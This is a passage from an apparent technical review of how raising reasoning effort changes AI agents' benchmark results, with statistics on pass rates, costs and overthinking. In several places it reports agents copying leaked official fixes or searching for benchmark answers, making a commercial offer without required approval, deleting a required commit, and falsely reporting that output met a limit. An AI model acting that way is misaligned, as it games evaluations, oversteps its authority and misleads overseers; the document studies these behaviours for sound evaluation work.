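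Four runs at each thinking level are not enough to rule out luck on a single task. Suppose an agent has a 30 percent chance of solving a task at either level. It will solve the task at least once in four runs at the lower level 76 percent of the time, and fail all four at the higher level 24 percent of the time. Both will happen in 18 percent of comparisons, making the task look like a regression even though more thinking made no difference.

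### Success once, at least once or every time

Repeated runs allow three measures of success, which *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports side by side. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single run. Pass@3 is the share of tasks that the agent solves in at least one of three runs, and pass^3 is the share it solves in all three. For any number of attempts *k*, and a task with *c* successes in *m* runs, the estimates are

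$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

averaged over all the tasks. If an agent solves a task in 6 of 10 runs, its pass@3 on that task is 97 percent and its pass^3 is 17 percent.

Two agents with the same pass@1 can differ in reliability. An agent that has a 50 percent chance of solving each task on any attempt has a pass@3 of 87.5 percent and a pass^3 of 12.5 percent. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest scores 50 percent on both. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 86.79 percent of the tasks at least once, but its estimated rate of succeeding 20 times in a row was 22.00 percent.

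More effort can improve one measure and barely change another. In *CoworkerBench*, raising effort from low to max increased Claude Fable 5.2's pass@3 by 16.0 points, its pass@1 by 8.7 and its pass^3 by 2.0, but only the pass@3 gain was statistically significant. The cost of a run rose from $1.05 to $7.54. Max effort made Fable 5.2 more likely to succeed at least once in three attempts, but there is little sign that it made the model more likely to succeed in all three. Claude Opus 5.5 improved significantly on all three measures, including a 15.6-point gain in pass^3.

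A deployed agent usually gets one attempt, so pass@1 is the basic measure of what a user can expect. Pass^*k* matters more when the agent does the same kind of job again and again and can't take back its mistakes. In one *CoworkerBench* task, the agent works as a programming director at a television station and needs the sales manager's approval before offering an advertiser a new slot. GPT-6.2 Astra at max effort did this correctly in one run of three, so the task counts as solved under pass@3. In the other two runs, it made the offer without approval, and in one of them it later tried to withdraw the offer.

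Pass@*k* is the right measure only if failed attempts do no harm and something reliable, such as a good test suite, can pick out the successful one. Sun and colleagues used this generous measure to count regressions on DeepSWE. Their counts are based on which tasks a model can solve in several tries, so a user who runs the agent once will see more failures at every thinking level.

### Leaked answers at high effort

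Higher effort can also raise a score by making an agent more likely to look up the answer. The version history in SWE-Bench Pro's original repositories could include the official fix. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9 percent of tasks at low effort and 75.0 percent at xhigh.

On one task, the agent with reasoning off worked out the fix from the problem description and the code, using 15 model calls and $0.19. With reasoning set to xhigh, it did the same work, then searched the version history, found the official fix, copied it over its own file and confirmed that the two matched exactly. This took 27 calls and $1.00. Both runs passed, so the score doesn't show the difference.

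When Sun and colleagues removed the history, they also blocked internet access except to approved sources of software packages. GPT-5.6 Sol still tried to find answers online on 9.1 percent of tasks at low effort and 68.2 percent at xhigh, but the block stopped these attempts. The model's scores on the 44 tasks changed as follows.

| Version of the benchmark | Low | xhigh | Gain from low to xhigh |
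|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.4% | 77.3% | 15.9 points |
| Corrected | 59.1% | 59.1% | none |

One model's entire gain from more effort disappeared on the corrected version, but other models kept some of theirs. DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 25.0 points from low to max effort on the original version and 18.2 on the corrected one. At their highest effort level, all eight models scored 11.4 to 29.5 points lower on the corrected version. Blocking the internet also removes legitimate help, such as documentation, which may explain part of the drop. But GPT-5.6 Sol lost only one task at low effort, where it rarely read the fix, and eight at xhigh, where it usually did.

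The correction follows an earlier audit by Jain, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, published by the coding-tool company Cursor. Jain had an AI auditor read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 at max effort on SWE-Bench Pro and found that in 63 percent of the successful runs, the model had retrieved the fix, mostly from the public web. On SWE-bench Multilingual, going from low to max effort raised the model's score by 11.7 points with normal access and 7.7 points without it, so about a third of the apparent gain came from the access. Jain saw smaller gaps for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but the result for GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that developers shouldn't assume the gap will be small.

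Jain's method is simple to copy. The harness deletes the version history before the agent starts, creates a new repository with a single commit and restores the original history only for scoring. Developers who test agents on their own past bugs need to do this too, because the version history contains the fixes. They should also read some of the transcripts. Kapoor and colleagues found in their logs that some agents had looked up a benchmark's answers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets.

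### Limits and graders that distort the comparison

Most evaluations limit how many tokens, turns, dollars or minutes a run can use, and slow runs reach those limits first. Under SWE-Bench Pro's scoring rules, any run that costs more than $5 fails, even if its fix passes the tests. In *CoworkerBench*, some runs of Claude Opus 5.5 at max effort hit a one-hour limit without passing, and the team repeated the affected tasks with a two-hour limit.

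If the deployed agent will face the same limit, a run that hits it is a real failure and belongs in the score. Otherwise, the developer should raise the limit until few runs reach it. Dropping those runs without saying so is a mistake, because the slow setting is then scored only on the tasks it finished. *Argo-Bench* compares effort levels only on the tasks that a model completed at every level. Every level is then judged on the same tasks, but anyone who does the same should report how many tasks they dropped and at which level.

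Graders make mistakes too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the company audited SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks using automated checks and reviews by experienced engineers. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken, and it has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark. If the 44 tasks that Sun and colleagues used are typical, about 13 of them are broken.

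Some of the broken tasks have tests that require details missing from the instructions, so they reject valid solutions. These tests favour an agent that copies the official fix over one that writes its own good fix. Other tests check too little and pass incomplete work, which hides the benefit of careful thinking. In the billing example, the quick edit breaks the receipt printer but passes the same test as the careful edit.

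Many tests use a language model as the grader, and people can check a sample of its verdicts. In *CoworkerBench*, reviewers and the model agreed on 94.7 percent of 150 runs, and in the eight where they disagreed, the model had passed work that the reviewers failed. The comparison between effort levels is roughly fair if the grader is equally lenient at both, but if it is more lenient toward longer and more thorough-looking work, high effort will seem better than it is. To check for this, a developer can have people grade some runs from each level without telling them which level produced each run.

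## Which agent tasks gain from more thinking

Agents gain most from extra thinking on long tasks that they fail at low effort because they skip a step, such as reading a file, testing an edit or warning a colleague. They gain little on tasks they already solve at low effort, or when they make mistakes they don't recognise. The evidence comes from tests of programming, office work, unfamiliar tools and web research. Most of these tests ran each task three times or fewer, so luck could explain many of the smaller differences.

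### Programming

In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov, Petrov and Baygeldin (2026) tested coding agents for the project behind Ruby on Rails, a web application framework. They used 20 feature tickets (written requests for new features) for an existing application called Fizzy. Each model attempted each ticket three times at its default effort and three times at its highest, for 60 runs per model at each level.

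The costs in the table are for all 60 runs. The last column divides the extra cost by the number of extra runs solved.

| Model | Effort | Runs solved (of 60) | Cost | Minutes per run | Cost per extra solved run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | medium → max | 21 → 32 | $150 → $398 | 9 → 24 | $23 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | high → max | 19 → 19 | $548 → $1,146 | 23 → 45 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | high → max | 15 → 19 | $591 → $902 | 24 → 33 | $78 |
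| GPT-5.6 Sol | medium → max | 11 → 17 | $45 → $221 | 11 → 30 | $29 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | medium → max | 0 → 16 | $1.69 → $29 | 3 → 19 | $1.71 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | medium → high | 17 → 14 | $175 → $191 | 27 → 25 | – |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | medium → max | 6 → 12 | $158 → $782 | 12 → 20 | $104 |
| Grok 4.6 | high → xhigh | 9 → 10 | $254 → $395 | 17 → 24 | $141 |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | high → max | 7 → 10 | $23 → $33 | 27 → 39 | $3 |

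Kryukov and colleagues withdrew one model's first score at max because the model had used outside help, and the table shows the rerun instead.

GPT-6 Astra, already the best model at its default level, went from solving 35 percent of runs to 53 percent at max effort, for 2.6 times the cost and almost three times the time. Claude Fable 5.1 stayed at 32 percent for twice the cost and time, and at max it failed the same tickets on the same checks. GPT-5.6 Luna went from 0 to 27 percent. At medium effort, Luna took 19 turns and three minutes per run and mostly guessed. At max, it took 90 turns and 19 minutes and ran the test suite five times as often. It solved three fewer runs than Fable 5.1 at max, which cost about 40 times as much.

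Luck is very unlikely to explain Luna's result. If effort made no difference, a split of 0 and 16 solved runs would occur about once in 100,000 comparisons. A gap as large as Astra's would occur about once in 20, and one as large as GPT-5.6 Sol's about once in four. Gaps of three or four runs, such as the gain for Claude Opus 5 and the loss for Gemini 3.8 Flash, would occur about half the time or more. These estimates are rough because they treat all 60 runs as independent, but the three runs of a ticket tend to succeed or fail together.

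Ruby on Rails (2026) ran each task three times as a compromise between run time and accuracy. On an earlier set of tasks, Fable 5.1 completed about 95 percent in preliminary runs but did worse in the official run, and the project attributed the drop to bad luck. Gemini's loss on the feature tickets also looks like luck. It failed all three runs on tickets it had solved in two of three attempts at medium, and on 16 of the 20 tickets it failed at the same points at both levels.

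Kryukov and colleagues also found a fault in their grading. The harness restored the application's original tests before scoring each run. This is fair for bug fixes, but developers who add a feature normally update the tests too. An agent that did both could finish the feature, fail an outdated test and score zero, so the team regraded every run on the feature tickets. The old rule may have penalized high-effort agents most, if they are more likely to update the tests.

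### How much extra thinking "max" buys

Moving from the default to max increased reasoning by very different amounts across models. OpenAI's models wrote about three to eight times as many reasoning tokens per turn. Claude Opus 5 wrote about 60 percent more, Grok 4.6 about 25 percent more and Gemini 3.8 Flash 3 percent more.

Gemini's drop from 28 to 23 percent is therefore almost no evidence about the value of thinking, because the model hardly thought any more than before. Kryukov and colleagues note that Claude Opus used much more reasoning but did not gain as much as OpenAI's models. But Opus increased its reasoning by only 60 percent, while the OpenAI models increased theirs by at least 200 percent, so a smaller gain is to be expected. Fable 5.1 is better evidence that thinking can fail to help, since its runs took twice as long and solved no more tasks.

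Part of the difference arises because the Claude models started at high effort, while OpenAI's started at medium, with most of their range still above that. *CoworkerBench* compared low effort with each model's top level, and among the three companies' recent models, Claude's reasoning token counts rose the most in absolute terms. Claude Opus 5.5 went from 751 reasoning tokens per run to 42,737, and Claude Fable 5.2 from 2,571 to 71,745. Gemini 4 Carbon's count rose less than fourfold, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which hardly reasons at low effort, reached only 9,637 at max.

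A finding that max effort doesn't help a model can mean that the model's default effort was already close to max. Developers reading such a result should check which level the comparison started from.

### Office work

*CoworkerBench* puts an agent in a simulated company for one workday, in one of 60 occupations, with other language models playing its colleagues. The work is technically easy, and the difficulty comes from dealing with colleagues, such as when the agent needs someone's approval or has to keep a secret. The 100 tasks have 566 checks in total, and a run passes only if it meets every check for its task.

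Nine models ran every task at both low effort and a higher level. The table gives the change in pass@1, the single-run success rate.

| Model | Effort | Reasoning tokens per run | Turns per run | Cost per run | Change in pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | low → max | 751 → 42,737 | 16 → 47 | $0.33 → $2.55 | +26.3 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | low → max | 6 → 9,637 | 22 → 53 | $0.43 → $2.28 | +13.5 |
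| Claude Fable 5.2 | low → max | 2,571 → 71,745 | 18 → 67 | $1.05 → $7.54 | +8.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | low → xhigh | 3,909 → 25,528 | 18 → 35 | $0.49 → $1.46 | +8.0 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | low → high | 11,101 → 41,299 | 36 → 37 | $1.01 → $1.38 | +7.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | low → max | 112 → 20,540 | 34 → 66 | $1.70 → $7.33 | +6.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 | low → max | 1,848 → 11,124 | 19 → 34 | $0.30 → $0.69 | +4.3 |
| DeepSeek 4.1 | low → max | 11,666 → 25,676 | 37 → 44 | $0.06 → $0.09 | +1.7 |
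| Muse Wonder 1.0 | low → max | 2,545 → 7,216 | 29 → 37 | $0.91 → $1.58 | +1.7 |

Only the gains for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra are statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But all nine models improved, which would be unlikely if effort did nothing, so most of the smaller gains are probably real too. The two models that gained least, DeepSeek 4.1 and Muse Wonder, also increased their reasoning the least, by factors of 2.2 and 2.8.

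Higher effort helped agents take required actions more than it helped them avoid forbidden ones. On checks that require an action, such as telling a colleague about a change, the pass rate across the nine models rose from 82.1 to 87.5 percent, which cut failures by 30 percent (95 percent interval 23 to 37). On checks that forbid an action, such as promising a customer something that a manager hasn't approved, the pass rate rose from 72.1 to 74.9 percent, which cut failures by 10 percent (3 to 16).

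The contrast is less certain than it looks from the two percentages. The gain on required actions was only 2.6 points larger than the gain on forbidden ones, and a task-by-task comparison narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.052). But a second way of sorting the failures showed a similar contrast. At higher effort, agents left less work undone, but how often they overstepped their authority or leaked private information did not change significantly.

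*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split in small teams. Its benchmark has 240 tasks in which a scripted teammate causes a problem, for instance by pushing for an unsafe shortcut or by becoming upset and withholding a fact the team needs. Models are scored only on tasks they can solve alone with all the facts, so a low score reflects poor teamwork rather than a lack of ability.

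Six models ran at their lightest available reasoning setting and again at high effort, with three runs per test. At high effort, five models gained 2.7 to 5.7 points, and Kimi K3.1 Pro lost 3.7. High effort cost 1.0 to 4.8 times as much as the lightest setting. Each model's overall score has a margin of error of about four points, so the individual gains are about as large as the uncertainty in a single score.

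More thinking raised scores by an average of 8.4 points on tasks that call for initiative and 6.9 points on tasks that involve a colleague's feelings. But the models did worse at handling conflict, where a teammate demands a worse split of resources and threatens to walk away. Claude Opus 5.5 gave in to this teammate in 90 percent of runs at the light setting and 96 percent at high effort.

That loss may not matter much in practice. Wu and colleagues give points for holding firm, but agreements in which a model gave in were worth 93 percent of the best possible total for the two sides, compared with 92 percent when a model held firm without fully succeeding. A developer might care about the concession itself in a negotiating agent, but probably not in an agent that only has to divide resources sensibly.

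Kimi K3.1 Pro lost 3.7 points overall, and 3.2 of them came from a 25.7-point drop in initiative, one of the eight dimensions of teamwork that Wu and colleagues score.

More thinking can also improve the quality of a finished document. Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, had agents build 101 financial workbooks from scratch. The hardest would take an experienced person an estimated 33 hours. Fixed rules and a language model checked each workbook against up to 126 criteria, such as correct answers, readable formulas and consistent units. Claude Fable 5.1, running in Claude Code, averaged 86.9 points out of 100 at low effort, 88.3 at high and 90.1 at max.

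The gain of 3.2 points is larger than it looks, because an agent that returned the input workbook unchanged would score around 50. Max effort recovered about a quarter of the points still missing at low effort. The gain is also too large to come from inconsistent grading. Repeated grades of the same workbook had a standard deviation of 3.0 points, which shrinks to about 0.3 in an average over 101 workbooks.

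But Fable 5.1 built each workbook only once per effort level, and Poeltl and colleagues give no uncertainty interval for the comparison. They also report the effort results only as average scores. An average can rise because the agent formats columns better, even if the financial model is still wrong. Even the best agent in the study passed only 16 percent of the tasks.

### Unfamiliar tools

Agents can usually tell what a tool does from its name. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, August 2026) removed this help by replacing the names of tools, such as `read_file`, and of their parameters and output fields with random codes. Agents had to find out what each of 28 tools did by trying it while they worked through five tasks in a row.

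The hardest versions of the test add three complications. The environment can shuffle which code belongs to which tool between tasks, valid commands can fail at random, as when a network connection times out, and some tasks limit the number of actions. Averaged over 15 models, agents completed 93 percent of the five-task episodes with normal tool names, 32 percent with scrambled names and 3 percent with all three complications added. Claude Sonnet 5 completed every episode when the names were only scrambled or shuffled between tasks, and none with all the complications combined.

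Higher effort raised completion rates, but the agents achieved this by trying more tools and used many more tokens. Toh and colleagues describe a better strategy, which they call cycle tracing. Suppose a code that used to read files now lists directories. The agent can check its notes for the code that used to list directories, try that one next, and follow the chain until it finds the code that now reads files. Extra reasoning didn't lead the agents to this strategy. They kept testing guesses they had already disproved or tried the tools one after another.

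Whether this gain is useful depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Trying every tool is fine in a sandbox with no limit on actions, but much less attractive if each attempt takes several seconds, changes real data or uses up a budget.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen 3.6 27B also ran with a persistent memory for written notes. With all three complications, the memory raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate from 20 to 50 percent. The average gain across the four models was 9 percentage points, and two of them still completed no episodes. These differences are uncertain because each condition had only 20 episodes.

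### Web research

In February 2026, FutureSearch, a company that makes AI research tools, reported in *Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy* that more effort often didn't help with web research. It tested models on more than 150 real tasks, such as finding a dataset, checking a claim or extracting a number. A follow-up post, *Anthropic is the only frontier lab where more reasoning helps performance*, added Claude Sonnet 4.6.

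| Model | Score at low effort | Score at high effort | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.4% | 54.9% | $0.27 → $0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.1% | 55.0% | $0.24 → $0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.9% | 54.8% | $0.31 → $0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 49.6% | 48.1% | $0.25 → $0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.9% | 47.9% | $0.05 → $0.14 |

FutureSearch says GPT-5 lost 3 points, but the scores it published differ by 1.5, or about two of the 150 tasks. It gives no confidence intervals. Sonnet 4.6's gain of 4.5 points, or about seven tasks, is the only difference in the table that looks large enough to take seriously, and even that could be partly luck. Three of the five models cost 48 to 180 percent more at high effort and showed no benefit, which is a safer conclusion than saying that more effort hurts.

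FutureSearch's explanation is that web research depends on finding and judging sources, while competition maths depends on long chains of deduction. Extra reasoning can't produce a fact that the agent hasn't found. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* reports similar results for open-weight models. Making search agents work for longer helped at first and then lowered their scores, and spending a modest amount of extra computation on checking candidate answers worked better. In web research, checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Combining extra computation with checking raised scores by up to 20 points on tests such as BrowseComp, whose questions require hard-to-find facts.

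FutureSearch concluded that only Anthropic's models benefited from the extra effort. But on the Rails feature tickets seven months later, OpenAI's models gained the most and Anthropic's gained little, partly because Anthropic's started from a higher level. On *CoworkerBench*, one model from each company gained the most. So how much a company's models gain on one kind of task doesn't reliably predict how much they will gain on other tasks, or how much its next generation will gain.

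### Whether newer models changed the picture

The best-known evidence against high effort is older and comes from the 2025 Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where Kapoor and colleagues found that higher effort lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons. They ran each model at two settings, with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 at no reasoning and high effort, and OpenAI's o4-mini at low and high effort. The tasks covered web navigation, programming, scientific research and customer service.

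Most results from the autumn of 2026, however, favor more thinking. The Rails tickets, *CoworkerBench* and the teammate benchmark give 24 comparisons between a lower and a higher effort level of the same model. The higher level did better in 21 of them, equally well in one and worse in two. The two losses were Gemini 3.8 Flash, which wrote only 3 percent more reasoning at the higher level, and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Many of the 21 gains are too small to mean anything individually, but if effort made no difference, there would be about as many losses as gains.

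Training may be one reason for the change. Developers now train models to work at several effort levels, as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Thinking Machines did with the models described in the first section, and this may help models make better use of a large thinking allowance. FutureSearch's results fit that idea, since Claude Opus 4.6 gained from high effort and Opus 4.5 didn't.

The kinds of task also changed between 2025 and 2026, which complicates comparison between the two years. *CoworkerBench* kept only tasks that at least one of four strong models had failed, which removes easy tasks where extra effort doesn't help. Some apparent gains may also come from leaked answers, as happened with SWE-Bench Pro. This is less of a concern for *CoworkerBench* because its agents work inside a simulated company.

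### Features of the tasks that gain

Size is one feature of tasks that gain from more thinking. In the first *Agents on Rails* report, before the feature tickets, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) gave models 21 small, self-contained jobs in another Rails application, such as a bug report or a security problem. At medium effort, GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in 73 percent of its 63 runs, which cost 91 cents in total. At the same effort level, it failed all 60 of its runs on the feature tickets.

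On a small enough task, more effort can add time without improving the result. *Effort is not a difficulty setting* (Saxton, 2026) tested one mid-sized model on a program with eight planted faults and a set of ten maths and counting problems, running each task three times at low, medium and high effort. All 18 runs got full marks, but high effort took about 50% longer than low effort on the program and about a third longer on the problems. Saxton adds that this shows only what can happen on small tasks and is not evidence about long, hard work.

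The gain from more thinking also depends on whether the agent can check its own work. The AI-tools company Latitude tested this with Claude Opus 5 at all five effort levels, and published its predictions before the runs. In the first part of the test, the agent had six bugs to fix and could run the tests as often as it liked. It succeeded in all 18 runs at each level. Each run cost $0.13 and took 22 seconds at low effort, compared with $0.24 and 50 seconds at max.

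In the second part, Latitude hid the tests and let the agent work on a single bug, with 13 runs per level.

| Effort | Low | Medium | High | xhigh | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs solved (of 13) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 8 |

The upward trend is very unlikely to be due to chance, although the difference between xhigh and max alone could be (*p* = 0.11). The bug was in a function that should run a piece of code once but sometimes ran it twice. In the failed runs, the agent explained the bug correctly but then rewrote a different file and changed a value that the hidden tests check. In the successful runs at max, the agent went back to the faulty function, added a five-line fix and left the other file alone.

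Without tests, max effort cost $0.39 per attempt, or about $0.63 per solved run. With tests, low effort cost $0.13 per solved run. Giving an agent a way to check its work can therefore be much cheaper than paying for more reasoning. But the second part of Latitude's experiment used only one bug, chosen because it was the only one in the company's set that had ever produced different results across models. The prompt also told the agent to change as little as possible, and Latitude suspects that higher effort mainly made the agent follow that instruction more closely.

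The Rails results show that more effort can help even when the agent can run tests. Luna could run Fizzy's test suite at both effort levels, but solved 0 runs at the lower level and 16 at the higher. This is probably because an existing test suite covers what an application already does, so passing it doesn't show that a new feature is correct. An agent can check a bug fix by seeing a failing test pass, but for a new feature it has to work out what the ticket requires, write tests and look for cases it has missed, which takes more turns.

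Extra thinking also helps less when the agent's mistake is one of judgment. *CoworkerBench* showed finished runs to five of the models and asked whether the agent had handled the day well, without listing the checks. Four of the five approved most of the failed runs. In 39 percent of the cases where a model approved a run despite a failed check that reviewers considered fair, the model described the act at fault and called it right. In another 47 percent, its reasons never mentioned the act.

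Those models could see the record of the whole day and had no other work to do, yet they still found nothing wrong. They even judged the unapproved offer to a television advertiser from the previous section acceptable every time they read it. An agent that believes it has the authority to make an offer will probably still believe so after another thousand tokens of thinking. Telling the agent in its instructions which decisions belong to someone else may help more than raising its effort level.

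The financial workbooks had similar failures. Misread instructions or a lack of professional judgment caused 85 percent of the Claude and GPT agents' calculation errors. One agent, for example, paid the full monthly salary twice a month. More reasoning might catch a mistake like that, because the instructions contain what the agent needs. It is less likely to help an agent follow a professional convention that it doesn't already apply.

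Finally, thinking helps when it leads the agent to look at something new. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a supplier told a university purchasing team that its prices would rise by 9 percent on Monday, and a colleague on leave had an order for £18,640 planned for that day. GPT-6 Astra found the order in the team's queue and placed it early, which saved £1,677. Claude Opus 5.5 read the supplier's message four times and protected its own orders, but never opened the queue. In the full study, models had noticed the need in only 12 percent of the runs where they failed to take initiative.

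Kimi K3.1 Pro did worse on initiative at high effort because it wrote more tokens but used fewer tools, so it read less of the shared workspace and missed the problem. Luna, by contrast, went from 19 turns per run to 90 on the Rails tickets. The number of turns isn't a perfect guide, since Gemini 4 Carbon gained 7.3 points on *CoworkerBench* with almost the same number at both levels, though that gain wasn't significant. Still, developers can compare what an agent opened, ran and asked at each effort level. If the higher level adds only reasoning, the agent will probably miss the same things it missed at the lower one.

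## How too much thinking makes an agent act worse

In the billing example from the first section, the slow agent suspected that another function might rely on the per-item tax figures, and it searched for one. If it had instead written two thousand words about whether such a function was likely, concluded that it wasn't, and edited the code without searching, it would have thought longer and still broken the receipt printer, which a two-second search would have prevented.

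Overthinking often only wastes time and money. But an agent can also reason instead of taking an action it needed to take, or reason itself into changing work that was already right. Both mistakes leave signs in the trajectory.

### Three patterns in early reasoning models

Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) were among the first to study overthinking in agents. For *The Danger of Overthinking*, they ran 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, collected about 4,000 trajectories, and described three patterns they called analysis paralysis, rogue actions and premature disengagement.

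In analysis paralysis, the agent plans at length and does little. One agent, asked to add a `--skip-checks` option to a program, wrote 20 planning steps, declared that the approach would be robust, and ended the task. In a rogue action, the agent sends several actions together before seeing the result of the first. An agent working on the documentation tool Sphinx edited a file and, in the same message, sent commands to confirm the edit and run a test script. In premature disengagement, the agent gives up or declares success without checking. One agent got a file-not-found error, apologised that it couldn't continue without help, and stopped.

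A language model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, scored each trajectory from 0 to 10 for these patterns without knowing whether the fix had worked. Models with higher average scores solved fewer problems. Each extra point was associated with a solve rate about 8 percentage points lower among reasoning models and about 16 points lower among other models.

That correlation is weak evidence that overthinking caused the failures. Weak models get stuck more often, and an agent that gets stuck and gives up fails the task and also scores high for overthinking. The scoring was also only lightly checked. Four experts scored 20 trajectories by hand, and the reported rank correlation of 0.8 compares average scores for four models. A random ordering of four models would agree that well about one time in six.

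A comparison within one model is more convincing. Cuadron and colleagues ran OpenAI's o1 twice per task at low effort and kept the run with the lower overthinking score. This raised the share of tasks solved from 21.0 to 27.3 percent, so the score is at least somewhat useful for identifying which runs fail.

These patterns are different from long reasoning. Cuadron and colleagues use "overthinking" to mean relying on internal reasoning while failing to seek feedback from the environment, and an agent can do that in very few tokens. The same model, o1, had a slightly lower overthinking score at high effort than at low effort (2.43 against 2.77), and it solved 29.1 percent of the tasks at high effort.

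The harness also mattered a great deal. When o1 at high effort called tools in its built-in format instead of writing commands as ordinary text, it solved 47.7 percent of the tasks and its score fell to 1.05. That improvement was bigger than the one from raising its effort from low to high. An agent that seems reluctant to act may be having trouble with the tool format, which changing its effort level won't fix.

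Researchers still use the three patterns. *ADORA* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models, includes them in the instructions for a model that scores overthinking. But sending several actions at once is no longer a clear sign of a problem. The agent that Sun and colleagues used on Terminal-Bench sends its keystrokes in batches by design. The mistake is sending an action that depends on a result the agent hasn't seen.

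### Reasoning in place of looking

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the same agent system with and without thinking. In this system, one model plans the work and hands jobs to helpers that search the web, run code or read files. With Alibaba's small open model Qwen3-8B in every role, letting the planner think raised accuracy from 12.7 to 23.0 percent on GAIA, a set of questions that require tools, and from 20.0 to 55.0 percent on competition maths.

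Thinking therefore helped overall, but it also turned some successes into failures. On one problem, the planner without thinking sent a calculation to the code helper and got the right answer. With thinking, it worked out the answer in its own reasoning instead of running code, and was confident in a wrong result.

In another case, thinking led the planner to write a search query that looked for confirmation of a strong belief it already had about part of the question. Without thinking, it worded the query neutrally and found the answer on the first attempt. In a third case, the planner reasoned that an old version of an online document was probably inaccessible, so it replied with a disclaimer without searching, even though the question asked for a single word.

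Comparing slow and fast runs of the same task makes these faults easier to spot. The slow run may be missing a tool call that the fast run made. A skewed query often contains the answer the agent expects. An agent that gives up too early says something is impossible without first trying and failing.

However, a missing tool call can be a sign of a problem without being proof of one. On the competition maths problems, the planner with thinking stopped calling tools altogether, and its accuracy nearly tripled. On GPQA's science questions, its tool calls fell from 72 to 5 while its accuracy rose from 42.4 to 58.6 percent. Reasoning can replace a tool when the model already has all the information it needs, as it often does for a maths problem but almost never does for a code repository it hasn't read.

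Prior knowledge can also improve a query. One GAIA question asked which type of model two studies of customer retention had in common. Without thinking, the planner ran a general search and took the first plausible answer. With thinking, it recalled what one of the researchers was known for, searched for both researchers by name, and found the right answer. The effect of a prior belief depends on whether the agent uses it to narrow the search to the right place or only looks for confirmation.

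Żywot and colleagues don't count how often each failure occurred, and all their examples come from one small model. But larger and newer models can fail in a similar way. Kimi K3.1 Pro lost points on the teammate benchmark at high effort because it wrote more and opened less of the shared workspace.

### Checking work that is already finished

Some agents overthink after they have done the work. Sun and colleagues classified the steps in their agents' trajectories by behaviour and counted three kinds of checking: planning a check, running one, and confirming that a result matched what the agent expected. They compared each model's lowest and highest effort levels on 30 Terminal-Bench tasks and 30 tasks from the corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro.

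On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 solved at both effort levels, the average number of checking steps rose from 6.6 at low effort to 12.3 at the higher level. On tasks it failed at both levels, the average rose only from 4.3 to 5.5. So the model added most of its extra checking on tasks it had already solved at low effort. On SWE-Bench Pro, all eight models checked more at the higher level, on both the tasks they solved and the tasks they failed.

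These counts can't show that checking is useless, because they cover only tasks whose result was the same at both effort levels. Any benefit from checking would appear on tasks that the model fails at low effort and solves at high effort. Another limitation is that Claude Sonnet 5, one of the models in the study, assigned the labels.

Two tasks show how an agent can check more and still fail. In `dna-insert`, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort reported that its output met a numerical limit, but the grader found that it didn't. The low-effort run passed. In `sanitize-git-repo`, which involves cleaning up a code repository, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did more checking at max effort than at lower effort, but it also rewrote the repository's history and removed a commit that the task required it to keep. The lower-effort run kept the commit and passed.

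With one run per level, either result could be luck, but the two results show different problems with self-checking. An agent usually checks its work against its own understanding of the task, so it won't catch a requirement it has misunderstood or overlooked. An agent that keeps working also has more chances to change something that was right.

A little arithmetic shows when another round of checking is worthwhile. Let $q$ be the chance that the current answer is right, $r$ the chance that another round repairs a wrong answer, and $b$ the chance that it breaks a right one. The round changes the success rate by

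$$\Delta = (1-q)\,r - q\,b$$

Suppose a round of checking repairs 20 percent of wrong answers and breaks 3 percent of right ones. If the agent is right half the time, the round raises accuracy by 8.5 percentage points. If the agent is right 90 percent of the time, the round lowers accuracy by 0.7 points, because few wrong answers are left to repair. At 90 percent, the repair rate $r$ has to be more than nine times the breakage rate $b$ for checking to raise accuracy.

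This is one reason the same effort level can help on hard tasks and hurt on easy ones. It also suggests that the type of check matters more than the number of checks. Running a new test against the real program can give a high $r$ and a very low $b$, while rereading and reconsidering the same code probably gives a lower $r$ and a higher $b$.

### Too much thought before a single tool call

Most agent runs are too long and varied to show exactly where extra reasoning causes harm. *Brief Is Better* (Qi, 2026) studies a much smaller decision, in which the model reads a request and descriptions of two to four functions, then has to choose the right function and fill in its arguments. For example, if the request is for the area of a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5, the model should choose the function that uses Heron's formula and pass it the three lengths.

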